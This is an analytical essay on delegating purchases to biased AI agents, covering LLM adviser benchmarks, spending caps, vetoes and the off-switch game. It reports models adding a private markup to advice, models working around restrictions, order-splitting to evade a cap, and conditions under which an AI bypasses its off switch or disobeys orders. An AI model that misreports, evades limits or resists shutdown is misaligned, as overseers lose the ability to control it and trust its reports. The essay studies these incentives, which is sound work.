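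Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put language models in the adviser's position in the same game as the purchasing example. Each model received a state between 0 and 1 to six decimal places, its own bias, and both sides' payoffs, then sent one short message. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. For the four positive biases, the most informative equilibria have 7, 4, 3 and 2 ranges respectively. Each model was tested on 200 states at each bias under three prompts: a neutral one, one telling it to maximise its own payoff, and one stressing honesty.

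Four of the eight models were reasoning models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama broke the required format in 16 per cent of its replies, so the pooled results exclude it.

The models reported the true figure plus their bias, rather than something vaguer. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also measured how much the messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The models scored 0.96 at the smallest positive bias and 0.82 at the largest, where the equilibria would score 0.53 and 0.18. The prompts that stressed payoff and honesty produced almost the same results, so a manager should not expect that asking for honesty will stop the models from adding their bias.

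A constant markup is harmless to a manager who knows about it. If the AI recommends $6,000 for a purchase that should cost $5,000, she deducts $1,000 and gets the right figure. But the models' recommendations were less regular at the larger biases. The losses that Hasani Balyani and colleagues report imply that someone who corrects for the markup would still typically be off by about $340 at a bias of $800 and $430 at a bias of $1,200. A reasonable guess for the purchasing agent is $400. The manager's loss would then be 0.0016, about a sixth of her 0.01 loss under delegation. The experienced buyer, whose own typical error is $800, would also do better using the corrected recommendation than deciding alone.

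How confident would a manager have to be that her AI behaves like this? Suppose that with probability h it reports the right amount plus its markup, and otherwise it plays the two-range equilibrium, and that she can tell from the message which it is doing. With the $400 error, her expected loss from taking advice is

0.0016h + 0.0308(1 − h),

which is below 0.01 if h is more than about 71 per cent. A more cunning AI would imitate a plain report and add $2,000. As long as she keeps her deduction at $1,000, she then overspends by $1,000, the same as under delegation. So if the manager can stick to a fixed deduction, the case for delegating largely disappears, apart from the time it takes her to make each purchase herself.

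That conclusion depends on the AI continuing to report plainly, and the benchmark is weaker evidence that it will. Its simulated reader learned from a model's past messages how to undo the markup. With such a reader, an adviser only hurts itself by being vague. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has, the models' own losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

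The reasoning models were capable of it. Given that hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct equilibrium range in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, while the four older models almost never did. Some of this may be recall, since the formula for the ranges is standard. Hasani Balyani and colleagues checked for recall by giving the models an impossible number of ranges. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and stated a range from the true equilibrium in up to 35 per cent of messages, but the other models almost never did. A vendor that trained its AI on how much customers end up spending would give it a reason to use such abilities.

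The markup may also depend on what other customers do. Ottaviani considers an adviser that cannot tell whether a given customer will correct its figures. If a share p of customers make the right correction and the rest take the figure literally, the adviser's equilibrium markup is b/(1 − p). When nobody corrects, the markup is b, as in the benchmark. When half of them correct, an AI with a $1,000 bias adds $2,000. The customers who correct spend the right amount, and the others overspend by $2,000. As more customers learn to correct, those who still take the figure literally do worse, although Ottaviani suspects that this may not hold where spending has an upper limit.

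A manager who relies on corrected advice should therefore log both the AI's recommendations and its purchases, because their markups may differ. If the markup in the recommendations grows after she starts deducting it, or if the AI switches from exact figures to vague ones, the AI is responding to her strategy, and Dessein's argument for delegation applies again.

### Asking several AIs

A manager could also consult AIs from different vendors and hope that their biases cancel. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that this can work even if no single AI's objective is close to hers. Their central condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' payoff functions is within a small distance of her own, apart from a constant. Suppose several drug companies each offer doctors a medical AI that favours good treatment but also leans towards the company's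 own products. If every relevant company takes part, the leanings cancel in the average, leaving the doctor's own aim.

In one model, each AI provider commits to a rule for how its system will respond in any conversation. The user knows these rules, talks to all the AIs, and then acts. If a single perfectly aligned AI could teach her the best action, then in every equilibrium she does almost as well with the misaligned AIs, losing at most 2ε.

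The purchasing example gives a short version of the proof. The example needs a second AI that always prefers to spend $1,000 too little. Whatever the manager spends, the average of the two AIs' losses equals her own loss plus b², so ε is zero. If either AI switched to revealing the right amount, the manager would spend it, and both AIs would lose exactly b². In equilibrium neither AI can gain by switching, so neither loses more than b². The average of their losses is therefore at most b², so the manager's own loss must be zero.

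By the same algebra, averaging can't eliminate bias when all the AIs err in the same direction. With squared losses, the weighted average of two biases lies between them. If one AI overspends by $1,000 and another by $500, any weighted average of the two still overspends by at least $500. To cancel the bias, the manager needs at least one AI that tends to underspend. Vendors that all gain from larger purchases are likely to err in the same direction, so adding more of them may not help.

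Collina and colleagues tested whether averages of models come closer to a target than single models do. They used 100 rewordings of one prompt to create 100 slightly different AI judges and had them rate 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted average was substantially closer to the original judge than the best single judge was. They found the same with film ratings and with people's answers to opinion surveys. The rewordings are an easier test of the theory, because errors made in attempting the same task are more likely to scatter around the target than commercial biases are. The survey data are a harder test, because they compare real people with existing models.

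Economists had already studied competition between informed parties who commit in advance to what they will disclose. Collina and colleagues recount that Ravindran and Cui (2020) found that parties with exactly opposed interests disclose everything, under a technical condition that fails if there are more possible states than actions. Gradwohl and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result for a receiver who listens to only one of several senders, but they assumed that any sender might share her preferences. Weighted averages allow for AIs that partly agree with one another and are all known to be biased.

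The two lines of work on AI disagree about whether an AI adviser can commit in advance to how it will respond. Collina and colleagues treat releasing a model with fixed weights as such a commitment. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that an AI adviser usually speaks after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify. Fixed weights do keep a model's behaviour steady between updates, but this helps the manager only if she has learned how the model behaves from a record of its past advice.

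She can use such a record without consulting every AI on every purchase. In another version of the model, she tries out all the AIs, then signs up with the one that serves her best. Near-optimal results are still guaranteed if a weighted average of the AIs' objectives comes close to hers. In the purchasing example, if the thrifty AI wins the contract and spends $1,000 too little, the lavish AI loses 0.04, because the company spends $2,000 less than that AI would like. If the lavish AI wins by giving accurate advice, it loses only 0.01. Each AI therefore has a reason to be more accurate than its rival.

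### Delegating to someone in between

Dessein also identified cases in which the principal should hand the decision to an intermediary, who takes the agent's advice. (Keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless her interests and the agent's conflict to an extreme degree.) Dessein's earlier working paper explains that intermediaries limit the principal's loss of control while preserving enough communication. An intermediary whose preferences lie between the principal's and the agent's learns more from the agent than the principal would and distorts the decision less than the agent would.

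Putting an intermediary in charge doesn't help when the AI has a $1,000 bias. Suppose the manager gives the decision to a department head who likes to spend $900 too much. The AI differs from the department head by only $100, so it can credibly report seven ranges, at a loss of 0.0033. The department head's own bias adds 0.09² = 0.0081. The total loss is 0.0114, which is worse than the 0.01 from delegating to the AI directly. An intermediary helps only when the AI's bias is above about $1,667.

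With a bias of $2,500, the benefit is clearer. The AI can tell the manager nothing, so deciding on its advice leaves her with a typical error of $2,887, and full delegation brings this down to $2,500. A department head who overspends by $1,250 can get two ranges out of the AI, and the manager's loss is

1/48 + 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.052,

a typical error of about $2,280. The first two terms come from the AI's vague advice and the third from the department head's own bias.

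An intermediary can also help by passing on advice without making the decision. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one. If the senior's bias is opposite to the junior's, the senior has an incentive to filter the junior's reports, which makes the junior willing to reveal more. The minister can then do better by keeping the decision than by delegating it, which reverses Dessein's conclusion. A company could try this by having a frugal AI summarise the purchasing agent's recommendations, provided the manager sees only the summary.

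## Setting limits on what the AI may choose

The manager can reduce the purchasing agent's overspending, and still use most of what it knows, by restricting the amounts it may choose.

### Where to set a spending cap

Suppose the AI may spend anything up to a cap c. It always wants the right amount plus b, so it gets its way when the right amount is below c − b, and each of those purchases costs the manager b². On larger purchases it spends c. Her expected loss is

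b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The second term is the integral of (c − s)², where s is the right amount, from s = c − b up to 1. Raising the cap changes the total at a rate of b² − (1 − c)². That rate is zero at c = 1 − b, where the loss is

b² − (4/3)b³.

*Delegation and Communication* (Arve and Honryo, 2015) reports the same cap and loss for any bias below 1/2 and credits the result to Melumad and Shibano (1991). At a bias of 1/2, the cap is $5,000. The AI's preferred amount is never lower than the cap, so it always spends $5,000, as an uninformed manager would.

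| Bias | Best cap | Typical error with full delegation | Typical error with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 | $931 |
| $2,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $1,713 |
| $3,000 | $7,000 | $3,000 | $2,324 |
| $4,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 | $2,733 |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,887 |

For the purchasing agent, the cap lowers the loss only from 0.01 to 0.0087. It helps more when the bias is $3,000. Full delegation then results in a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.083 from deciding alone, but a $7,000 cap reduces the loss to 0.054. A limit can therefore justify delegating to an AI that is too biased for full discretion.

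A cap can also make delegating worthwhile for the experienced buyer, who has so far kept the decision. If she caps each purchase at $1,000 below the top of the $2,771 range that her research leaves open, delegating reduces her typical error from $800 to $720. With a cap of this kind, she gains from delegating as long as the bias is below $1,386, half the width of her range.

The cap is $9,000 because that is the average right amount for the purchases on which the AI reaches it. The AI reaches the cap whenever the right amount is above $8,000, and those amounts range up to $10,000. If the manager knew only that the AI had reached the cap, she would choose $9,000 herself. The cap still equals this average when some amounts are more common than others, so she can find it from her purchase log. She picks a trial cap and averages the right amounts for all the purchases on which the AI would have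 spent at least that much. She lowers the cap if the average is below it and raises it if the average is above it.

Any cap below $8,000 leaves the manager worse off than no cap. With a cap of $7,000, for example, the purchasing agent's typical error would be $1,238.

### When a single range is best

Besides setting a cap, the manager could also forbid a range of amounts in the middle. Suppose she bans amounts between $5,000 and $7,000. When the AI would otherwise spend $5,500, it now spends $5,000, and when it would otherwise spend $6,500, it spends $7,000. If all amounts are equally likely, the increases and decreases cancel on average and only add scatter, which raises the loss on the affected purchases from 0.01 to 0.0133. If small purchases are much more common than large ones, the ban lowers spending more often than it raises it, and the reduction in overspending can outweigh the scatter.

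Holmström proved in 1977 that a single range is optimal when the state is uniform, losses are quadratic and the bias is constant. Ball and Gao give a simple condition that covers other distributions. If f(s) is the density of purchases with right amount s, a single range is optimal when

f′(s)/f(s) > −1/b for every s,

that is, when the density never falls too steeply. With a $1,000 bias, the condition holds as long as purchases become less common by no more than 63 per cent with each extra $1,000. With a $3,000 bias, the limit is 28 per cent.

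Alonso and Matouschek allow the bias to vary with the state. Their test uses a quantity they call the backward bias,

T(s) = F(s)·[y_A(s) − m(s)].

Here F(s) is the share of purchases for which the right amount is s or less, m(s) is the average right amount for those purchases, and y_A(s) is what the AI would spend when the right amount is s. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates the result that if T is strictly convex, meaning that its slope keeps rising, the best delegation set is a single range, a single action or no action at all. With a constant bias, the second derivative of T is f + b·f′, which is positive exactly when Ball and Gao's condition holds. Alonso and Matouschek show that their conditions for a single range hold when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

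Amador and Bagwell's 2013 conditions also cover non-quadratic losses. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025) restate them in *Generalized Delegation*. The agent's payoff from action y is t·y + g(y), where t is its private information, with distribution F and density f, and g is strictly concave. The principal's payoff is w(t, y). Let y_A(t) be the agent's favourite action, w_y the principal's gain from a slightly higher action, and κ the lowest value of w_yy/g″, the ratio that measures how sharply the principal's payoff bends relative to the agent's. A cap that begins to bind at t = h is optimal if three conditions hold.

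1. κF(t) − w_y(t, y_A(t))·f(t) does not fall as t rises towards h. In the purchasing example, this is the density condition again, and it rules out any benefit from a gap below the cap.
2. w_y(t, y_A(t)) ≤ 0 at the lowest t. The AI does not want too little even on the smallest purchase, so the manager needs no floor.
3. κ(t − h)(1 − F(t)) is at least as large as the integral of w_y(u, y_A(h))·f(u) from u = t to the highest value, for every t from h upwards, with equality at h. In the purchasing example, the equality means that the cap equals the average right amount of the purchases that reach it. The inequality means that permitting some higher amounts as well would not help.

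*Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) reaches the same conditions for a single range under weaker technical assumptions. It does so by proving that choosing an agent's limits is mathematically equivalent to choosing how much to tell an agent who is free to act.

### When to leave a gap

An AI could respond too weakly to the facts instead of adding a constant amount. Suppose its preferred spend rises only from $3,333 to $6,667 as the right amount rises from $0 to $10,000. With full discretion, its typical error is $1,925. If the manager permits only $2,500 and $7,500, the AI picks whichever is closer to its preferred spend, and the typical error falls to $1,443.

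That is an instance of a result by Melumad and Shibano. In their setting, the agent's favourite action is t, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the principal's is a·t + k. When a > 2 and 1 − a < k < 0, the principal's favourite action starts below the agent's, rises more than twice as fast, and ends above it. Amador and colleagues report that the best delegation set in this case consists of two actions, both more extreme than anything the agent would choose freely.

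The right action may also change sharply as the state changes. Amador and colleagues study a case in which the principal's preferred action is 0 in low states and 1 in high states, with a quick rise in between, while the agent's preferred action rises steadily. If the quick rise covers the middle quarter of the states, the principal does best to ban all actions between about 0.07 and 0.93 and let the agent choose freely outside that range. A company that rarely needs anything between a basic licence and the full package is in a similar position.

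All of this assumes that the AI already knows the right amount. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent has to work to find out, and the principal can't see how hard it tries. The best delegation set often has a cap and also a gap around the choice that the agent would make if it learned nothing. An uninformed purchasing agent would aim for $6,000, the average right amount plus its bias. If the manager bans amounts between $5,000 and just over $7,000, the uninformed agent has to settle for $5,000. Under a $9,000 cap, this raises the AI's gain from investigating by about 12 per cent. When the AI learns nothing, the ban also helps the manager, who would choose $5,000 herself. This explains Ball and Gao's finding that a principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one when the effort needed to get information falls within a certain range, because she can make staying uninformed worse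 for the biased agent while losing little herself.

They find that leaving a gap in the permitted actions is optimal when the agent's bias is small. With a large bias, the cap may already exclude the action the agent would choose without information, so a gap adds nothing. If getting information takes a great deal of effort, it can even help to permit one action that both the human and the agent consider too high in every state, because the agent then has more to gain from finding out whether the state is very high. How far this applies to an AI depends on its training. An AI rewarded for finishing quickly may act as if investigating took effort.

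An agent may also learn in stages. For example, an AI might know at first only that a purchase will probably be large, and learn the right amount after collecting quotes. In *Optimal sequential delegation*, Krähmer and Kovac (2016) let the principal offer a menu of delegation sets, and the agent picks one before it learns the rest. Ball and Gao note that a single range for everyone remains optimal if the bias is small enough, and that when a menu does better, it includes sets with gaps. Menus can also help a principal who doesn't know how biased the agent is. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* finds that one cap for all agents is best if the principal's payoff function is curved enough. Otherwise, she does better by letting each agent choose between a cap and a set that allows more extreme actions but has a gap.

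### Setting limits without knowing what is likely

To calculate a cap, the manager has to know how common purchases of each size are. A company entering a new line of business may not know this. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who knows the range of possible states and the bias but not the probabilities, and who wants to minimize the expected loss in the worst state.

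If the manager has to fix the delegation set in advance, she cannot guarantee a loss below b² or 1/4, whichever is smaller. Full delegation guarantees a loss of at most b², so no fixed set has a better guarantee for any bias up to $5,000. The $9,000 cap has the same guarantee because its largest error is also $1,000. A manager who doubts her figures can therefore keep the cap without weakening this guarantee.

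She can improve the guarantee by drawing the limits at random. If the bias is $5,000, for example, she can fix the spend at $2,500 with probability 1/3 and otherwise let the AI choose anything from $5,000 to $10,000. The fixed amount works well for small purchases but badly for large ones, and the range does the opposite, so mixing them lowers the worst expected loss from 0.25 to 0.1875.

The optimal random rule always permits a default action

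a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b))

and always forbids everything between a₀ and 2b − a₀. With some probability it also permits a range above this gap, with a random floor and ceiling. The gap is necessary because the AI's target is above the default even on the smallest purchase, so it would take any slightly higher amount on offer. The worst expected loss is a₀². With a $5,000 bias, the default is $4,080, the gap runs to $5,920, and the worst typical error falls from $5,000 to $4,080.

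For the purchasing agent, the same formula reduces the worst typical error from $1,000 to $999.94. At a bias of $3,000, the improvement is still only $145. Random limits are therefore hardly worth using unless the bias is very large. However, *Delegation without Priors* proves that the rule stays optimal even when the principal knows only an upper bound on the bias, as long as she uses that bound in place of b. The company could also run the rule as an approval process in which it announces the floor, lets the AI either accept the default or apply for more, and decides the application by lottery.

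### One budget for many purchases

Purchases compete for money, which a separate cap on each one does not take into account. Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, studies agents that make several decisions at once. For example, an AI might handle two purchases and want to spend $6,000 too much on each. This bias is too large for any cap on a single purchase to help, but the manager can fix the total at $10,000 and let the AI divide it. Because the bias is the same for both purchases, it cancels out, and the AI gives more to whichever purchase needs more. The manager's typical error per purchase is $2,041, compared with $2,887 if she decides alone. Kleiner proves that when the ideal amounts for two purchases are uniformly distributed, fixing the total is optimal for any bias of $5,000 or more.

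The benefit grows with the number of purchases. With n independent purchases and a fixed total of n × $5,000, the expected loss per purchase is about 1/(12n), whatever the size of the constant bias. With about ten or more purchases, a fixed total does better than a separate $9,000 cap on each. For 100 purchases and a total of $500,000, the typical error is about $289. Kleiner credits Frankel (2016) with showing that suitable limits of this kind bring the loss per decision toward zero as the number of independent decisions grows.

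Three more conditions must hold before the manager can rely on a fixed budget. The AI must know all the needs before it spends the money, or early purchases will use up the budget. The needs must not all rise together, as they might in a year of rapid hiring. The bias must also be similar across purchases. If the AI adds nothing to each hardware purchase and $2,000 to each software purchase, and the company buys equal numbers of each, a fixed budget makes the AI underspend on hardware by about $1,000 per purchase and overspend on software by the same amount. With only two purchases and a bias below $5,000, the ideal limit is also more complicated than a budget, because the rate at which the AI may trade spending on one purchase for spending on the other must vary.

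A limit on spending can work better than a limit on quantity if the AI also negotiates. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2025) models a purchasing division that values each unit more than its organisation does and buys from a supplier whose costs only the supplier knows. The division offers the supplier a menu of prices and quantities. Under a standard condition on what the division knows, the organisation should let it offer any menu that keeps expected spending below a cap. The division and the organisation both want to buy any given quantity as cheaply as possible, so the organisation has no reason to interfere with the bargaining. If the organisation can control only the final contracts, and high-cost suppliers are relatively common, a maximum price for each quantity works just as well.

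### Making the limits hold

A company can impose a delegation set on an AI agent in several ways. A payment card with a limit caps the agent's spending. A tool allowlist restricts it to approved programs and websites. A restricted account might let it read contracts but not sign them. In each case, a separate system blocks the forbidden action, whereas a cap that appears only in the AI's instructions works only if the AI follows it.

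As Carlier and Davidson noted, results like these assume that the limits hold. Anthropic reported in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its models had worked around restrictions. Suppose that the cap holds on a share q of purchases and that the AI spends what it likes on the others. The manager's loss is then

b² − q·(4/3)b³.

Delegating to an AI with a $3,000 bias still beats deciding alone if the cap holds more than 19 per cent of the time. If the bias is $4,500, the cap has to hold more than 98 per cent of the time, because the case for delegating then depends almost entirely on the cap. Both figures assume that an AI that gets past the cap does nothing worse than overspend by its usual amount. If the AI might be hostile, other measures are needed, such as quotas and restrictions on what it can see.

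An AI can also get around a spending cap by splitting a purchase. If the cap is $9,000 per order, it can still spend $10,000 by placing two orders for $5,000 each. The company can prevent this by adding a monthly limit for each supplier.

Exceptions also weaken a cap. In one version of Arve and Honryo's model, the agent can show the principal the true state, and the two then settle on a compromise. The agent does so whenever it expects to do better under the compromise than under the cap. In equilibrium, the delegation set shrinks to a single action and every decision ends in negotiation, so the manager has to take part in every purchase. With a $1,000 bias, she still does better than under the cap unless the compromise gives the AI more than about 93 per cent of the extra it wants.

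The hardest part may be deciding what to put on the list. A contract has a price, a length, a level of security, data-sharing rules and cancellation terms. Six such features with ten possible settings each give a million possible contracts, too many for anyone to check. A price cap limits only one feature, so the earlier AI that ignored security would choose the same insecure products under a $9,000 cap. An allowlist excludes any contract that nobody has considered, whereas a list of banned contracts permits it. But a single allowlist entry, such as a web browser, can make a vast number of actions possible.

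A short list of standard contracts avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose a lawyer and a security reviewer approve nine contracts, priced from $1,000 to $9,000 in steps of $1,000, and the AI may choose only among them. The manager's typical error on price would be $966, compared with $931 if the AI could spend any amount up to $9,000.

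## Keeping a veto or an off switch

Unlike a cap, a veto lets the manager judge each proposal as it comes. But the agent adjusts its proposals to get them approved. For this reason, Dessein found, a veto usually hurts the manager unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

### How a veto hides information

Suppose that whenever the manager rejects a proposal, the company spends $5,000, the amount she would choose on her own. The AI purchasing agent would like to propose $1,000 more than the right amount every time. But if it did, she could work out from a $6,200 proposal that the right amount is $5,200, and she would reject the proposal because $5,000 is only $200 off. She would reject such proposals for every purchase that should cost between $4,000 and $6,000, so the AI does better by being vague about the right amount for those purchases.

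In the equilibrium that conveys the most information, the AI still proposes the right amount plus $1,000 when the right amount is below $4,000 or above $8,000. In between, it uses only three figures:

- $5,000 when the right amount is between $4,000 and $5,000
- $7,000 when it is between $5,000 and $7,000
- $9,000 when it is between $7,000 and $8,000.

A proposal of $7,000 tells the manager that the right amount averages $6,000. That is exactly halfway between the proposal and the default, so she is just willing to approve. She approves everything else too, and her loss is

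b² + (4/3)b³ = 0.0113.

Having a veto raises her typical error from $1,000 to $1,065, even though her records would contain no rejections.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, point out that a manager with a veto loses detail, as with advice, and overspends, as with full delegation. They also show how to construct every equilibrium of the veto game and confirm that Dessein used the most informative one. In their main application, a patient can refuse a treatment but can't prescribe another, and the doctor earns more by treating more. The doctor misreports the diagnosis to avoid a refusal, and the misreporting can hurt the patient more than the extra treatment does.

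Mylovanov (2004) restates Dessein's threshold in *Veto-Based Delegation*. With a uniform state and a default d, full delegation is better than keeping a veto whenever the bias b is at most (1 − d)/3. For a $5,000 default, the threshold is a bias of $1,667. Above the threshold, the veto is better if the principal is not too averse to risk. With a bias of $6,000, for example, the manager's loss under full delegation is 0.36. With the veto she can't lose more than 0.083, because she could always reject everything.

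### Choosing a better default

The published version of Mylovanov's paper, *Veto-based delegation* (2008), proves that a veto can match the best delegation set if the principal chooses the right default. In the purchasing example, that default is $9,000, the same as the best cap. When the right amount is below $8,000, the AI proposes $1,000 too much and the manager approves, because $9,000 would be even further off. When the right amount is above $8,000, the AI's preferred amount is over $9,000, but the manager would reject that, so the AI proposes $9,000.

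| If the manager rejects, the company spends | Typical error |
|---|---|
| (No veto) | $1,000 |
| $0 | $1,033 |
| $5,000 | $1,065 |
| $9,000 | $931 |

When rejection means buying nothing, the AI is vague only about small purchases. It proposes $1,000 for anything that should cost less than $1,000, and $3,000 for anything that should cost between $1,000 and $2,000.

A $9,000 default works because it makes her threat to reject believable. Suppose the AI proposes $10,000. It gains from approval only if the right amount is above $8,500, and those amounts average $9,250, which is closer to $9,000 than to $10,000, so she rejects the proposal. If the default were $5,000, the same reasoning would lead her to approve. In another equilibrium with the $5,000 default, she rejects everything above $9,000, which reduces her loss to 0.01, the same as under full delegation. But to reject a $10,000 proposal,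 she would have to believe that the right amount was probably below $7,500, which makes little sense. Mylovanov acknowledges that a veto typically allows several equilibria and that the two sides may not settle on the one the principal wants.

The good default also looks perverse, since the company would spend $9,000 every time its manager rejected a purchase, and she has to commit to that. Mylovanov proves that the result fails if she can choose some smaller amount after a rejection, because she would use it to correct the AI's bias. If she can enter any figure, the AI is again only advising her, and the typical error is $1,756. By this reasoning, purchasing software should let her approve or reject an amount but not edit it. She should be able to edit it, however, if the AI reports the right amount plus a simple markup, as language models did in the cheap-talk benchmark, because she can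 then subtract the markup.

In return, the manager has to specify only one default instead of a list of permitted contracts. A veto can reproduce every delegation set unless the AI goes too high on small purchases and too low on large ones. The AI that responded too weakly to the facts did both, so a veto could not reproduce every set for it.

Not everyone agrees that vetoes usually hurt. In Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (2007), a veto beats delegation for any feasible difference in preferences if the veto makes the agent drop low-quality proposals. Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that Marino's disagreement with Dessein comes from different assumptions about how common each state is, rather than from Marino's lower default, as some economists think. They also show that under a suitable distribution of states, Dessein's result reverses even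 with a high default. A company whose AI often proposes purchases that nobody needs may therefore want a veto. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, consider an agent whose preferences don't depend on the state, such as an AI that always wants the most expensive option. They find that a form of veto is optimal if the principal is more risk-averse than the agent.

These models also leave out faults other than price. For example, the AI that ignored security, with a total loss of 0.26 per purchase, might do so in only some of its contracts. If the manager spots one of these and falls back on a safe $5,000 contract, her expected loss is 0.083, a reduction of about 0.177. On an ordinary purchase, the veto adds 0.0013 to her loss. It is therefore worth keeping if she catches such a fault at least once in about 130 purchases, which requires her to read the contracts.

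### When the AI doesn't know what she will accept

So far the manager's preferences have been known and the AI has had the private information. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) instead studies a proposer who wants one particular action but doesn't know what the person with the veto wants. The proposer can offer her a menu, from which she picks an option or rejects them all.

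Suppose an AI always wants to spend $10,000, and rejection means spending nothing. If it offers only $10,000, the manager accepts when her ideal amount is above $5,000. If her ideal amount is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10,000, she accepts half the time and average spending is $5,000. Letting her choose any amount gives the same average with less variation, so an AI that dislikes risk lets her choose. If the likelihood of each ideal amount is instead proportional to its size, she accepts the single offer 75 per cent of the time. Average spending is then $7,500, compared with $6,667 if she chooses freely, so an AI that cares only about the average offers only $10,000.

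When the menu is a single range of options, Kartik and colleagues find that the person with the veto gets less discretion if her preferences are more likely to match the proposer's. The proposer gives her a choice only to avoid a veto, and a veto is less likely when they agree. In Holmström's theory, closer agreement gives an agent more discretion because the principal wants to use what the agent knows. A manager who usually agrees with an AI that behaves like this proposer should expect it to show her fewer alternatives.

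### Why an AI might leave its off switch alone

A veto is useless if the AI can act without submitting a proposal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when an AI would choose to submit one. It is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be negative. It has three options:

1. Act at once, bypassing the human. This is worth E[U] on average.
2. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
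3. Propose the action and wait, so that the human can switch it off.

The human knows the action's payoff, U, and the AI doesn't, but both receive it. A rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting for the human's decision is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as much as acting at once or switching off. Suppose an action has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4, while waiting is worth 8, because the human stops the action in the bad case. The AI therefore does better by keeping the off switch, even though the action's expected payoff is positive.

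Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume no inherent conflict between the two sides. To drop that assumption, let the AI also receive a private benefit b whenever the action goes ahead. (This b is an amount of payoff, not a distance between two spending levels.) Acting at once is now worth E[U] + b to the AI. Waiting is worth the same except when U is negative or zero, where the human stops the action and the AI gets nothing. The AI therefore defers only if

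b ≤ E[−U | U ≤ 0].

The right side is the average harm in the cases where the human would intervene, which is 20 in the example above. The next table gives this average for an AI whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution.

| Mean of U | Standard deviation | Largest b at which the AI defers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

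A more confident AI stops deferring at a lower level of bias, provided that "confident" means it expects any harm to be small. An AI that is 99 per cent sure of a good result still defers at any bias up to 50 if it expects a harm of 50 in the remaining 1 per cent of cases.

If the AI's beliefs are accurate, a small bias does little damage here. The AI bypasses the human only when b exceeds the average harm she would have prevented, so her expected loss from being bypassed is less than b. If U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, that loss is only 0.004, because she would rarely have intervened. If the AI is overconfident, the loss can exceed b. Suppose an AI with a bias of 0.3 believes U has this distribution, so it acts at once, but U really has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The human then gets 0 on average, when she would have got 0.40 with a working off switch.

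Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if a designer makes the AI less certain than the evidence warrants, it has trouble picking out actions worth proposing. They also note that in their game the AI learns about U only from the human's decision. An AI with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### When the human makes mistakes

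Even an unbiased AI may have reason to bypass a human who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, however much is at stake. An unbiased AI that would otherwise act then defers only if

ε ≤ E[max(−U, 0)]/E[|U|].

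With a mean of 0, the limit is 50 per cent. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 0.4 per cent, so an error rate of one in 200 would make the AI stop deferring. The original game makes a more favourable assumption about the human, that she errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the AI's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

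A well-informed AI will also see some reasonable human decisions as mistakes. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites a finding from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. This is a serious limit for delegation, since people usually delegate to an AI because it knows something they don't. If the purchasing agent has read a usage log that its manager hasn't, it may expect her to cancel a purchase she would want if she had read the log.

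In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied the same tension with a human who gives orders. They compared a robot that always obeys with one that infers the human's preferences from her orders and acts on its best estimate. They proved that the ideal robot always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise the robot does better by sometimes disobeying, and it has more to gain from doing so in the long run when her orders are worse.

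That proof assumes the robot has the right model of what people care about. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Similarly, a purchasing agent whose model ignores security would treat an order for a more expensive but safer product as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features to the robot's model made it more obedient and did much less harm. Milli and colleagues suggest having the robot obey for a trial period while it records what it would have done. Their robot should almost always agree with a human's first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that its model is missing something and that it should keep obeying. They recommend erring on the side of obedience until models improve.

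### Learning when to ask

Overman and Bayati extend the off-switch game to a long series of decisions. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act ("play") or defer ("ask"), and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees.

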